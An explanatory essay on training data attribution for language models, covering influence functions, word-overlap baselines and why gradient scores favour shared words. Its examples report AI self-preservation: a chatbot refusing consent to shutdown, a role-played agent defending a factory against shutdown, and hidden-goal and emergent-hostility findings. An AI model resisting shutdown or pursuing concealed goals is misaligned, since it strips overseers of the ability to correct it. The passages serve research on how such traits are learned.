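# Word Overlap and Abstract Meaning in Training Data Attribution for Language Models

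## What training data attribution measures

Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular behavior of a trained model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied one such method to a chatbot's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For the smallest language model they examined, with 810 million parameters, the top-scoring training passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but were about unrelated subjects, such as Anglican bishops. For the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the top-scoring passages included a scene from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer faces termination and pleads with the crew to stay.

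Some results suggest that larger models learn more from meaning and less from wording, but other studies of large models have found that the top-ranked training examples mostly share wording with the model's output. These findings are hard to compare without knowing what the score used to rank the examples measures.

### From a training passage to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest phase, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts those tokens. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it,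 so a token with probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 and a token with probability 1/100 has a loss of 4.6. The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. Fine-tuning, a later and shorter phase, trains the pretrained model on chosen material, such as sample dialogues, to turn it into an assistant.

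An attribution study starts from a query: a prompt together with the completion whose causes the researcher wants to find. The direct approach would be to delete one training example, retrain the whole model and see how the completion's probability changes, but that takes one training run per example. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought from robust statistics into deep learning in 2017, replace the retraining with a calculation on the finished model. Give one training example a tiny bit of extra weight, work out how the best parameters would shift, and follow that shift through to the query:

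$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $\theta$ the parameters, $L$ the loss, and $f$ the log-probability of the query's completion given its prompt. The result is a single number called the influence score.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient, with the minus sign, is the direction in which more weight on $z$ would push the parameters. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse rescales the push so that the parameters move much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves sharply. One example barely moves the parameters in the sharply curved directions because the rest of the training data holds them in place.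 The query gradient, on the left, converts the resulting movement into a change in the completion's log-probability.

The middle factor, the inverse Hessian, can change which passage ranks higher. Suppose a model has two parameters, the loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second, and the query's log-probability rises equally with both. Passage A pushes the first parameter by 5, and passage B pushes the second by 1. Without the Hessian, A scores 5 and B scores 1. Dividing each push by the curvature gives A 0.05 and B 1, so B ranks higher.

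The sign convention for influence scores differs between papers. Grosse and colleagues measure influence on the log-probability, so a passage with a positive score makes the completion more likely. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) measures influence on the query's loss, so helpful examples have negative scores.

The Hessian is also the hardest factor to compute. For 52 billion parameters it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues first replace it with a better-behaved approximation, the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, and add a small constant $\lambda$ along the diagonal (damping) so that the matrix can always be inverted. Then they approximate $G$ with EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which ignores interactions between layers of the network. Within each layer, EK-FAC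 builds the curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 instead of one of a million by a million. The eigenvalue correction re-estimates the curvature along each direction defined by the two small matrices.

The approximation seems good enough for ranking. On the 810-million-parameter model and five queries, including the shutdown reply, EK-FAC did about as well as an older, far slower iterative method, and both beat the plain product of gradients, which leaves out the Hessian. The plain product's top passages had no noticeable relation to the query, while EK-FAC's clearly shared tokens with it. This makes it harder to attribute the small model's shared words to a poor approximation of the Hessian. However,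 the calculation covers only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters. It treats the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, as fixed, so it may miss influence that runs through them.

### How large a score is

In the scores Grosse and colleagues report, a 1 means that adding one more copy of the passage to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by *e*, about 2.72. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries whose distributions they plotted had a passage above 1. For a query in which an assistant turns down a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness, the influential passage they print for the largest model scored 0.126, which corresponds to an increase of about 13 percent in the reply's probability.

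If a completion has 60 tokens and the model gives each of them probability 1/2, its log-probability is about −42, and a passage with an influence of 0.1 accounts for almost none of it. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the completions they examined came from the combined contributions of many examples. Influence was still concentrated in their 22-billion-parameter model, where the top 1 percent of passages carried between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A list of the ten top-attributed examples therefore shows only the extreme tail of a wide distribution. A theme in that list is evidence about what kind of text has the strongest individual influence, but most of the total influence could come from different kinds of text.

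The replies came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the scores came from pretrained models smaller than the one the assistant was built on. The scores can help explain how a model learned to give such a reply before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant gave it.

### A small change around the finished model

The derivation of the influence formula assumes that training ended at a single best setting of the parameters. This is false for large networks, because developers stop training before the loss has settled and many different settings would fit the data equally well. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured the consequences on small networks. They deleted one training example at a time, 20 per network, and compared the estimated change in test loss with three references: retraining from the original starting point,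 retraining from the finished parameters, and a quantity they named the proximal Bregman response function. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and each reference for networks that classify handwritten digits, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Network | Retrained from the start | Retrained from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
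| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions per network, the individual cells are noisy, but every value in the first column is close to zero. The estimates for these networks barely predicted the results of full retraining.

The last column shows what they do forecast. The proximal Bregman response solves a modified training problem around the finished parameters $\theta^s$:

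$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions on the rest of the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, and for the usual language-model loss, this term amounts to training on the finished model's own predictions as if they were the right answers. The middle term rewards a lower loss on the example $z$, and the last term penalises moving the parameters far. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the damped formula with $G + \lambda I$ is the exact influence for this problem. The score thus describes how the finished model would change if one passage were given slightly more weight while the model's other predictions stayed much the same, not what the model would have become without that passage.

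How worrying this is depends partly on how good a standard retraining is. Bae and colleagues point out that retraining a half-converged network also trains it for longer, and the extra training can obscure the effect of the deleted example. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) add that two runs on identical data produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random, so a single retraining combines the example's effect with chance. They also derive influence functions, under other assumptions, as the limit of a method that differentiates through the whole training run. This derivation does not require a single best setting of the parameters, and it justifies the formula better than the original did.

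The more serious worry is that a score computed at the end of training doesn't capture how influence changed during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, tracked influence in a small network as it learned the features of animals and plants. Early on, while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about the sparrow. Later, while it was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example hindered learning about the sparrow. In the Pythia language models, influence between tokens that form a repeated pattern began to build after about 128 training steps, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. Grosse and colleagues say their method would likely miss the formation of complex circuits and global rearrangements of a model's representations. If a model acquires an abstract concept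 during such a transition, the passages that triggered it could score near zero in the finished model. Nobody has checked whether this happens for a concept like self-preservation.

Studies can also be expected to disagree somewhat even when none of them contains an error. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model of clothing images simple enough to compute each kind of influence accurately. They ranked training examples by the effect of one extra training step on each, and again by the effect of re-optimising the parameters after slightly reweighting each, which is what the inverse Hessian represents. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of actually removing or reweighting data.

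### Counting shared words

To tell whether top-attributed examples share more than words with a query, researchers use measures of word overlap from search engines, which don't depend on the model. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) scores a document by the query words it contains, giving more weight to words that occur often in the document and less to words that occur in many documents. According to lecture slides from Stanford, BM25 refines TF-IDF by making each repetition of a word add less to the score and by penalizing long documents.

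Take the query "I do not want to be shut down" and two documents:

- "The council voted to shut down the old mill."
- "The robot begged its crew to let it live."

Suppose the collection holds 1,000 documents, with "to" in 900 of them, "down" in 100 and "shut" in 10. The simplified BM25 that Grosse and colleagues use only checks whether a word is present, and it weights each word by its rarity: 0.11 for "to", 2.30 for "down" and 4.56 for "shut". The council document contains all three words and scores about 7, while the robot document contains only "to" and scores 0.11. A human reader looking for the source of a machine's wish to stay on would pick the robot document.

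Studies of training data attribution use BM25 both as a baseline and as a filter. As a baseline, it shows what a method can find without consulting the model. As a filter, it reduces the compute needed for a search, because computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues tried keeping only the 10,000 passages with the highest word-match scores for each query, and warned that this would hide cases where a model generalises between texts with few tokens in common. The two uses conflict, because some of the word overlap in a filtered study's results comes from the filter rather than the model.

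### Three ways two texts can be alike

The council sentence has lexical overlap with the query, which means that it contains the same tokens, whatever they mean. The robot sentence has semantic similarity, because it shares the query's theme but uses different words. Paraphrases and translations are also semantically similar to the original. Translation is an especially clear example, since the Turkish "Kapatılmak istemiyorum" means "I do not want to be turned off" and has no word in common with the English.

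Two texts are structurally similar when they share grammar or a procedure, even if they have no words or topic in common. "The boy hurt himself" and "Most senators contradict themselves" share only the rule that the pronoun must agree with the subject. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* gives an example of shared procedure from the same research, an arithmetic word problem. The small model's most influential training passage shared the word "clip" with the problem but was otherwise unrelated, while the large model's explained the reasoning for a similar problem. Influence is abstract when the passage shares theme, structure or procedure with the query but few of its words.

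In ordinary text, shared wording and shared meaning usually occur together. A passage stating where Marie Curie was born will usually contain "Marie Curie" and "born", so it matches a question about her birthplace in both wording and meaning, and a high attribution score could come from either. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a passage may score highly because of some other feature that tends to accompany the one under study. Gradients also tend to align when two texts contain the same tokens, so high scores for passages with shared words are expected under almost any account of how the model learned. Distinguishing between these accounts requires passages that score highly with almost no words in common, or score low despite sharing many.

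## What each pattern would imply about how a trait is learned

A trait is a disposition that a model shows across many prompts, such as hostility, a wish not to be shut down, or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Attribution studies score one reply at a time. To infer a trait's origin from the training examples ranked highest for a reply, a researcher needs a hypothesis about how text could have produced the trait, and several quite different hypotheses fit the same reply.

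Suppose a user objects to a correct answer and the assistant gives in, saying "You're absolutely right, I apologize for the confusion." On the phrase account, the model learned that these words tend to follow an objection. On the character account, it learned from novels, forums and customer-service transcripts what a people-pleaser is like, and it continues the dialogue as that character would. On the accumulation account, the sycophancy is the combined effect of a huge number of texts, most of them unrelated to flattery, that each slightly raised the probability of "right", "apologize" and the format of a polite reply.

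### Phrases

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known statement of the phrase account. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities about how words combine and "without any reference to meaning". It argues that the training data contain only the form of language, not the speaker's intentions, so a model can learn only patterns in form. Slides by Bender (2026) restate this argument with a thought experiment about an octopus, an intelligent learner with access only to form. On this account, a trait would be a collection of patterns in form. The 2021 paper gives sexism as one example. Some texts refer to women doctors as if "doctor" by itself meant a man, and a model trained on them picks up the association.

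The strong claim that language models in general can only recombine familiar phrases now looks wrong. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of invented languages with features rare or unknown in real languages, and no sample sentences. Following familiar word patterns would often have given the wrong answer. Over 50 runs per model and rule, the outputs tended to move in the direction the instructions called for, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. A system limited to recombining familiar phrases shouldn't be able to do this.

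However, they also found that familiar-sounding text still strongly influenced the output. A model capable of abstraction may still have learned any individual trait as a phrase, much as a person who understands gratitude says "no worries" without thinking.

### Characters

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the text's likely author, such as beliefs and goals, and that these inferences shape the continuation. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to chatbots that seem to fear for their survival. The training data contain many characters who say "I", nearly all of them human and mortal. When a pretrained model continues a dialogue in which someone threatens the speaker, a likely continuation is what a human character would say. This could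 happen even if the data contained no chatbots facing shutdown, although science fiction includes many.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extended this to finished assistants. In their view, pretraining gives the model a repertoire of characters, and post-training (the fine-tuning phase) selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They predict what a training example will teach by asking what sort of character would respond that way. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code that users didn't ask for also leads it to express a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. It would also explain why this doesn't happen when the training prompts ask for insecure code, since writing the same code on request implies nothing bad about the writer. The phrase account does not easily explain the hostility, because insecure code and threats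 share almost no wording.

Some of the other evidence from Marks and colleagues fits either account. In one test, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips. They think the model drew on a stock character, the misaligned AI. But writing about AI risk also puts hidden goals and paperclips close together, so a learned association between the words would also explain the result. In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 and then began its answer with "No". They suggest the model failed to reconcile two beliefs about the Assistant. A habit of opening such answers with "No" seems a simpler explanation.

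The paper on the persona selection model leaves open how complete that account is. It also warns that researchers may find representations left over from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in the account's favour.

### Many small effects

The accumulation account comes mainly from the influence measurements. In his talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse said the results fell somewhere between a few examples dominating and every example contributing a little.

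This finding doesn't establish the accumulation account. Thousands of passages about flatterers could jointly teach a model to flatter, which would still fit the character account. The accumulation account also claims that most of the contributing texts have nothing to do with the trait. Testing that claim would require looking at passages far below the top of the ranking, where individual scores are small and noise is a bigger problem.

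### Telling the accounts apart

The accounts make different predictions when a researcher changes the query, the training data or the model.

| Change | Phrase account | Character account | Accumulation account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the query | The trait weakens, and different passages rank at the top | The trait and most of the top passages stay | The trait stays if the common words and the format do |
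| Translate the query | English passages lose their influence | English passages keep much of their influence | Only shared names, numbers and formatting carry influence across |
| Reverse the order of key phrases in a training passage | Influence falls sharply | Influence mostly survives | The influence of individual words survives |
| Remove documents by keyword and retrain | The trait disappears if the keywords cover the phrases | The trait survives, because texts with other wording teach it | The trait weakens a little |
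| Remove documents by meaning and retrain | The trait survives if the phrases also occur in unrelated texts | The trait mostly disappears | The trait weakens a little |
| Train a larger model | Top passages still share wording with the query | Top passages share less wording and more theme | No clear prediction for the top of the list |

These are tendencies, and real models will probably show mixtures. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's internal representation of a sentence is closer to that of a paraphrase or to that of a sentence that shares its words but differs in meaning. In both pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the sentence with shared words was sometimes closer. A paraphrase could therefore weaken a trait somewhat even if the trait is based on a concept, so how much the trait weakens matters more than whether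 it weakens at all.

If influence falls when the word order is reversed, this does not prove that the model learned only a phrase. The model could have stored an abstract relation in one direction only, which would also make the influence fall.

The two removal tests are the most direct, but keyword and meaning filters catch many of the same documents. The informative documents are those that only one filter catches, such as a story about a machine pleading for its life that never mentions shutdown, or a council report about shutting down a mill. Bender, Gebru and colleagues expected word lists to miss a lot of abusive text, because much of it contains no taboo word. If removing the documents caught by either filter barely changes the trait, that supports the accumulation account, but it also supports the possibility that the data carried the trait without any visible sign, as has happened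 in some fine-tuning experiments.

### From a list of passages to a trait

Most attribution studies run none of these tests on a trait and only produce a list of influential passages. The list isn't enough to show that the model learned self-preservation as a concept, even if the top twenty passages are about survival and share few words with the reply. It also isn't enough to show that the model learned a phrase, even if "continue existing" is all the passages share with the reply. Either conclusion requires that the list represents the total influence, the reply represents the trait, the scanned model represents the assistant, and the passages actually contain the theme a reader sees in them.

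The top of a ranking may hold little of the total influence. Influence scores add up, at least to a first approximation. Suppose twenty passages about survival each score 0.1, and 50,000 unrelated passages each score 0.0005. The survival passages contribute 2 and the unrelated ones 25, but a reader of the top twenty sees only passages about survival. This example is invented but realistic. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million passages in most of their searches. The top 1 percent of 10 million is 100,000 passages, and in the model they checked, the top 1 percent held at most about half of the positive influence. They suspect that the true concentration is higher, because random effects that should cancel out inflate the total.

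The same problem affects lists of top passages that share words, since many thematically related passages could rank just below them. Grosse and colleagues found no passages about complex planning among the most influential ones for the role-played replies, and took this as weak evidence against planning. But they acknowledge that if a model had learned to plan, the influence could be spread over so many examples that none would reach the top.

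Grosse and colleagues also filtered the lists they printed. They measured how concentrated each passage's influence was on particular tokens and left out the most concentrated passages, which often seemed irrelevant to the query. Their measure equals 1/√*n* when *n* tokens share the influence equally, so it is 0.71 for two tokens and 0.58 for three. Their cutoff was 2/3, so the filter removed passages whose influence rested on roughly one or two tokens. We would expect to see such passages if the phrase or accumulation account were true, and Grosse and colleagues say it is still unclear whether these passages' scores are errors or real influence. The filter makes every list look somewhat more meaningful than the raw ranking, but it can't easily explain why the lists looked more abstract for larger models, because the cutoff was the same at every model size.

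The second problem is that a query is only one wording of a trait. Grosse's team asked an assistant to plan the production of many paperclips while thinking like a superintelligent agent, and it proposed defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. For the largest model they scanned, the top passages were about the dangers of advanced AI, which looks like abstract influence. But Grosse mentioned in the talk that the same question about staplers doesn't get such a response. If the disposition disappears when one noun changes, it is unlikely to be a general trait. Perhaps "paperclips" cues a character, but scanning the paperclip query alone can't show that. Scanning twenty wordings and looking for passages that recur would be much more informative.

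The wording problem is worse when the query is a statement the model makes about itself. Han and colleagues (2025) found in *The Personality Illusion* that models' self-reported traits do not reliably predict their behaviour. Instructing a model to adopt a persona changed its self-reports in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on what it did. The training data behind an assistant's statement that it would prefer to continue existing may therefore differ from the data behind an attempt to disable an off switch.

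Scans of pretrained models can also miss dispositions that fine-tuning creates. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that assigned it one of two tasks by coin flip: a dice problem for heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The message ended at "it came up", and the model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, including ones with heads and tails swapped, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained version typically gave each outcome about 50 percent, so it had no preference for a scan to explain.

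How much this matters depends on what post-training does. If it mostly selects among characters the model already has, a scan of the pretraining data could still find where the character came from, but not why post-training selected it. If post-training builds new dispositions, the scan may find nothing relevant. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments in which some forms of training on human feedback strengthened a model's stated desire for self-preservation, which is compatible with both accounts.

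Finally, people are good at finding themes. Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote of model-generated text that "coherence is in fact in the eye of the beholder", and the same applies to a list of passages. The top passages for the shutdown reply include one about a man dying of thirst in the desert and one about a quarrel among the body parts of someone with a chronic illness. Grosse and colleagues describe the common theme as a desire to go on living. Someone else might say that both are about physical misery, or just that both are informal stories told mostly in the present tense.

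To provide an outside view, paid crowdworkers summarized the top passages and interpreted their relationship to the query. They found most of the passages relevant. But asking people how two texts are related encourages them to find a connection. Mixing in random passages without telling the workers would show how often they find a connection where there is none.

Passages chosen by BM25 would be an even better comparison. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared the training examples that different methods ranked nearest to questions in a fact-tracing dataset. For one test question, a gradient-based method and BM25 agreed on only one example in five, yet most of the examples on both lists had answers in the same semantic category as the question's answer. For another question, BM25's examples had no apparent relation to the question.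 Word matching alone can produce a list that looks thematic, so a thematic list is evidence of abstract influence only if it looks more thematic than BM25's list for the same query.

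## Why gradient scores reward shared words

Gradient-based scores favour passages that share words with the query, in large part because of how the gradient is computed. Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers. At each position in a text, a linear layer multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce the output $Wa$. Training also computes an error vector $e$ for each position, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the layer's outputs. Each weight connects one input to one output, so its gradient at that position is the input times the output's error. The matrix of these products is the outer product $ea^\top$. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backward Lens* that the gradient for a whole text is the sum of these outer products, one per position.

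The simplest attribution score multiplies the query's gradient and the training passage's gradient weight by weight and adds up the results. For outer products, this sum splits into two factors, an identity that *AlphaToken* (2026) proves for single tokens. Summed over positions, it gives

$$\nabla L_q\cdot\nabla L_z=\sum_i\sum_j\,(e_i\cdot e'_j)\,(a_i\cdot a'_j)$$

where $i$ runs over positions in the query and $j$ over positions in the training passage. A pair of positions adds a lot to the score only if the errors are similar and the inputs are similar too. A 60-token query and a 512-token passage have 30,720 such pairs in every layer. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses the same factorisation to save compute, because it gives the product for every pair of examples in a batch without building any of the gradients.

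### The output layer

The last linear layer turns the model's internal vector at a position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In this layer's error vector, the entry for the correct next token is its predicted probability minus 1, and the entry for every other token is its predicted probability.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, "stop", "halt", "fish" and "blue", and the model gives each a probability of 1/4. If the correct next token in the query is "stop", the error vector is (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A training position where the next token is also "stop" has the same error vector, and their dot product is 0.75. If the next token in the training passage is "halt", the error vector is (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25) and the dot product is −0.25. The dot product is also −0.25 for "fish", so the synonym scores no better than an unrelated word.

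The synonym scores lower when the predictions are more realistic. Suppose a word for stopping is likely at both positions, so the model gives "stop" and "halt" probabilities of 0.45 each and the other two tokens 0.05 each.

| Next token in the training passage | Error similarity, uniform prediction | Error similarity, "stop" and "halt" likely |
|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| halt | −0.25 | −0.49 |
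| fish | −0.25 | −0.09 |

The synonym "halt" scores lowest because it competes with "stop" for the same probability. A training step on "halt" in a similar context would make "stop" less likely there, so the low score isn't an error in the method.

The other factor, input similarity, tends to be high when the preceding text is similar, because the model's internal vectors are then similar too. The largest contributions therefore come from positions where the same next token follows similar text, often as part of a shared phrase. The size of the error also matters. If the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.97 at both positions, and 0.01 to each of the others, the error similarity falls from 0.75 to 0.0012. Shared words therefore add a lot when the model gives them a low probability and almost nothing when it predicts them easily. BM25 similarly gives more weight to rare words.

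The output layer's effect on gradient scores depends on which parameters a study includes. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) measured gradient size in each layer on web text and found a sharp peak at the output layer across model sizes, while each internal layer held only a few percent. A plain product of gradients over all parameters could therefore mostly compare next tokens. But Grosse and colleagues left the output layer out of their scores, so it cannot directly explain the shared phrases they found in their smallest model.

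### Errors passed back to earlier layers

To get the error for the layers below, training multiplies the output error by the output layer's weights, which contain one embedding vector per token. Katz and colleagues show that the result is a weighted sum of token embeddings, in which the correct token's embedding dominates and has a negative weight. The model's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, also carry this vector back to every earlier layer.

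Synonyms can get credit when the error is passed back through the output embeddings. Suppose the embeddings are (2, 1) for "stop", (2, −1) for "halt", (−2, 1) for "fish" and (−2, −1) for "blue". They average to zero, so under a uniform prediction the error passed back is minus the correct token's embedding. The error similarity is then 5 between two positions followed by "stop", 3 between "stop" and "halt", and −3 between "stop" and "fish". The synonym gets more than half the credit of the exact word because training has placed the two words' embeddings close together.

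In real models, the exact word still seems to dominate. Katz and colleagues computed the gradient that would teach GPT-2 small to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", and translated the errors at each layer into the nearest tokens. Across most layers, the result was "Paris". Some positions gave related words, such as "Macron", and in the top layers only "Paris" received a meaningful update. The translation is less reliable for early layers, and one edit to a small model can't show how much meaning the errors carry in a large one. Still, the result suggests that scores computed on the internal layers also inherently favor the same next token and, to a lesser extent, related ones.

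### The embedding layer

The first layer of the network, the word-embedding layer, looks up a vector for each token. This is equivalent to multiplying the embedding matrix by a vector with a 1 for that token and 0 everywhere else. The input similarity of two positions is therefore 1 if they hold the same token and 0 if they don't, so only tokens present in both texts can contribute to this layer's part of the gradient score.

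Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, nevertheless recommended computing influence on this layer. They argued that the score depends on how the model used each shared word, not just on how many words are shared, because the error for each word has passed back through the whole network. In a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, they compared the gradients for "not" in three examples. The similarity was 0.34 between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", which both express dislike, but −0.05 between the first of these and an example containing "not only started playing the piano".

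The score also depends on which shared word matters to the prediction. One training comment in the toxicity dataset contained both "lazy" and "end". For one toxic test comment, "lazy" accounted for −7.6 of a total score of −9.2, and for another, "end" accounted for −3.12 of −3.45.

For texts with no words in common, Yeh and colleagues point to the special start and end tokens that many models add to every input. All texts share these tokens, and the tokens' gradients can reflect the meaning of the whole text. The start and end tokens gave a similarity of 1.15 between "I don't like him" and "She doesn't love to read", each with its premise, but −0.05 between "I don't like him" and a reworded version of the piano example. Their deletion tests on examples with very little word overlap also supported the claim.

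That work used classifiers that read a whole text at once and output a single label. In a model that reads from left to right, an end token can affect only the predictions after it, so its gradient contains no information about how the model predicted the text before it. A start token's gradient could still contain this information, because the token comes before the whole text.

### Top, middle and bottom layers

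The two ends of the network favour shared words for different reasons. Near the output, the errors depend mostly on the next token, while near the input, the input vectors depend mostly on the current one. In the middle, the inputs also contain information from the surrounding text, and the layers above have altered the errors. If this account is right, scoring different layers of the same model should produce different lists of training examples.

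For their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues took the 10,000 highest-scoring passages from a full scan and ranked them again using only the bottom, middle or top third of the layers. One query was the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". For the top third, the highest-ranked passage explained retail inflation in India and repeated "Consumer Price Index" several times. For the bottom third, the highest-ranked passage was a report on the monthly American index, which also contained the phrase. For the middle third, it was a guide to economic indicators such as the trade deficit, personal spending and consumer confidence that never mentioned the index.

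The other query was a role-play about a superintelligent AI. The passage ranked first by the top third was about business management and shared the words "survive and thrive" with the completion. The passage ranked first by the bottom third was about faked "superintelligent video". The middle third ranked first an essay on why a robot told to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its own off switch.

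These are only two queries, although Grosse and colleagues report the pattern as a general tendency. The choice of candidates may also hide part of the pattern. A passage had to score well across all layers to enter the 10,000, so one with strong influence in the middle layers and opposing influence elsewhere could have been excluded before the comparison.

Averaged over 50 queries, influence in this model was spread almost evenly from the bottom layers to the top, but individual queries differed a lot. For famous quotations and simple facts, most of the influence was in the upper layers, while for arithmetic, code and translation, most was in the middle. For role-play queries, it was also concentrated in the middle, with some at both ends. A study that uses simple factual queries should therefore find more shared words than one that uses reasoning queries, even with the same model and method.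 The smallest model had a roughly similar but less consistent pattern, with no clear pattern for maths and coding queries.

Researchers disagree about which layers give the best scores. Yeh and colleagues preferred the embedding layer because gradients in later layers look more alike across examples, which produces large scores that cancel out. In a small news classifier, the average similarity between examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found that this cancellation is an unreliable guide to choosing layers. They added noise to fine-tuning data for four models of up to 7 billion parameters, removed the 30 percent of examples with the worst scores and retrained. Middle attention layers gave better estimates than embeddings. The test measured how well the scores find bad training examples, not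 how abstract the top examples are, but it gives some independent support for looking at the middle of the network. It also makes it more of a concern that the large scans omitted attention layers.

### Repetition, length and normalisation

Repetition raises the score because the score adds up every pair of positions. A word that appears twice in the query and ten times in the passage produces twenty matching pairs. Unlike BM25, a sum of gradients doesn't discount repetitions. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, give an example from their method, TrackStar. A model wrongly completed "Présent is in the following language:" with "English", and the third-ranked passage was a string of website notices, each a version of "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages". Grosse and colleagues found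 that in their smallest model, five passages that mostly repeated tokens such as "add" outranked the passage they chose to print for an arithmetic problem.

Long texts have a related advantage. Their gradients tend to be larger because they are sums over more positions, and Chang and colleagues found that uncorrected scores often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. The usual remedy is to divide each gradient by its norm (its size as a vector), so that only its direction affects the score.

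In a simplified case, suppose every token contributes a gradient of length 1, the query's gradient points the same way as one particular word's gradient, and the gradients of all other words point in unrelated directions.

| Passage | Score before dividing | Gradient length | Score after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, word appears once | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 400 tokens, word appears once | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
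| 400 tokens, word appears ten times | 10 | 22.1 | 0.45 |

The repetitive passage has the highest score by a wide margin before the division, but the four-token fragment ranks first afterwards, even though it uses the word only once and contains almost no information about it.

Sindlinger and colleagues normalised their scores and looked at the ten highest-ranked sentences for each of a set of facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia. About 22 percent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and most of these mentioned one of the right names. They attribute this to the normalisation. A high share of name matches in such a study is therefore partly due to the scoring formula.

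The raw score estimates how much a passage would change the query's probability, while the normalised score estimates that change relative to the size of the passage's gradient. Chang and colleagues found that dividing by the gradient's size also improved the measured effect of the retrieved passages on the model, so normalisation probably removes more noise than it adds. Grosse and colleagues didn't need normalisation to correct for the number of tokens, because all their training passages were 512 tokens long.

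### What curvature correction changes

The two-factor structure survives when the score includes the inverse Hessian. In K-FAC, the simpler form of EK-FAC, each pair of positions contributes

$$(e_i^\top S^{-1}e'_j)\,(a_i^\top A^{-1}a'_j)$$

where $A$ and $S$ are the same two small matrices that EK-FAC starts from, $A$ for the layer's inputs and $S$ for its errors. Inputs and errors that are common across the training data count for less, and unusual ones count for more.

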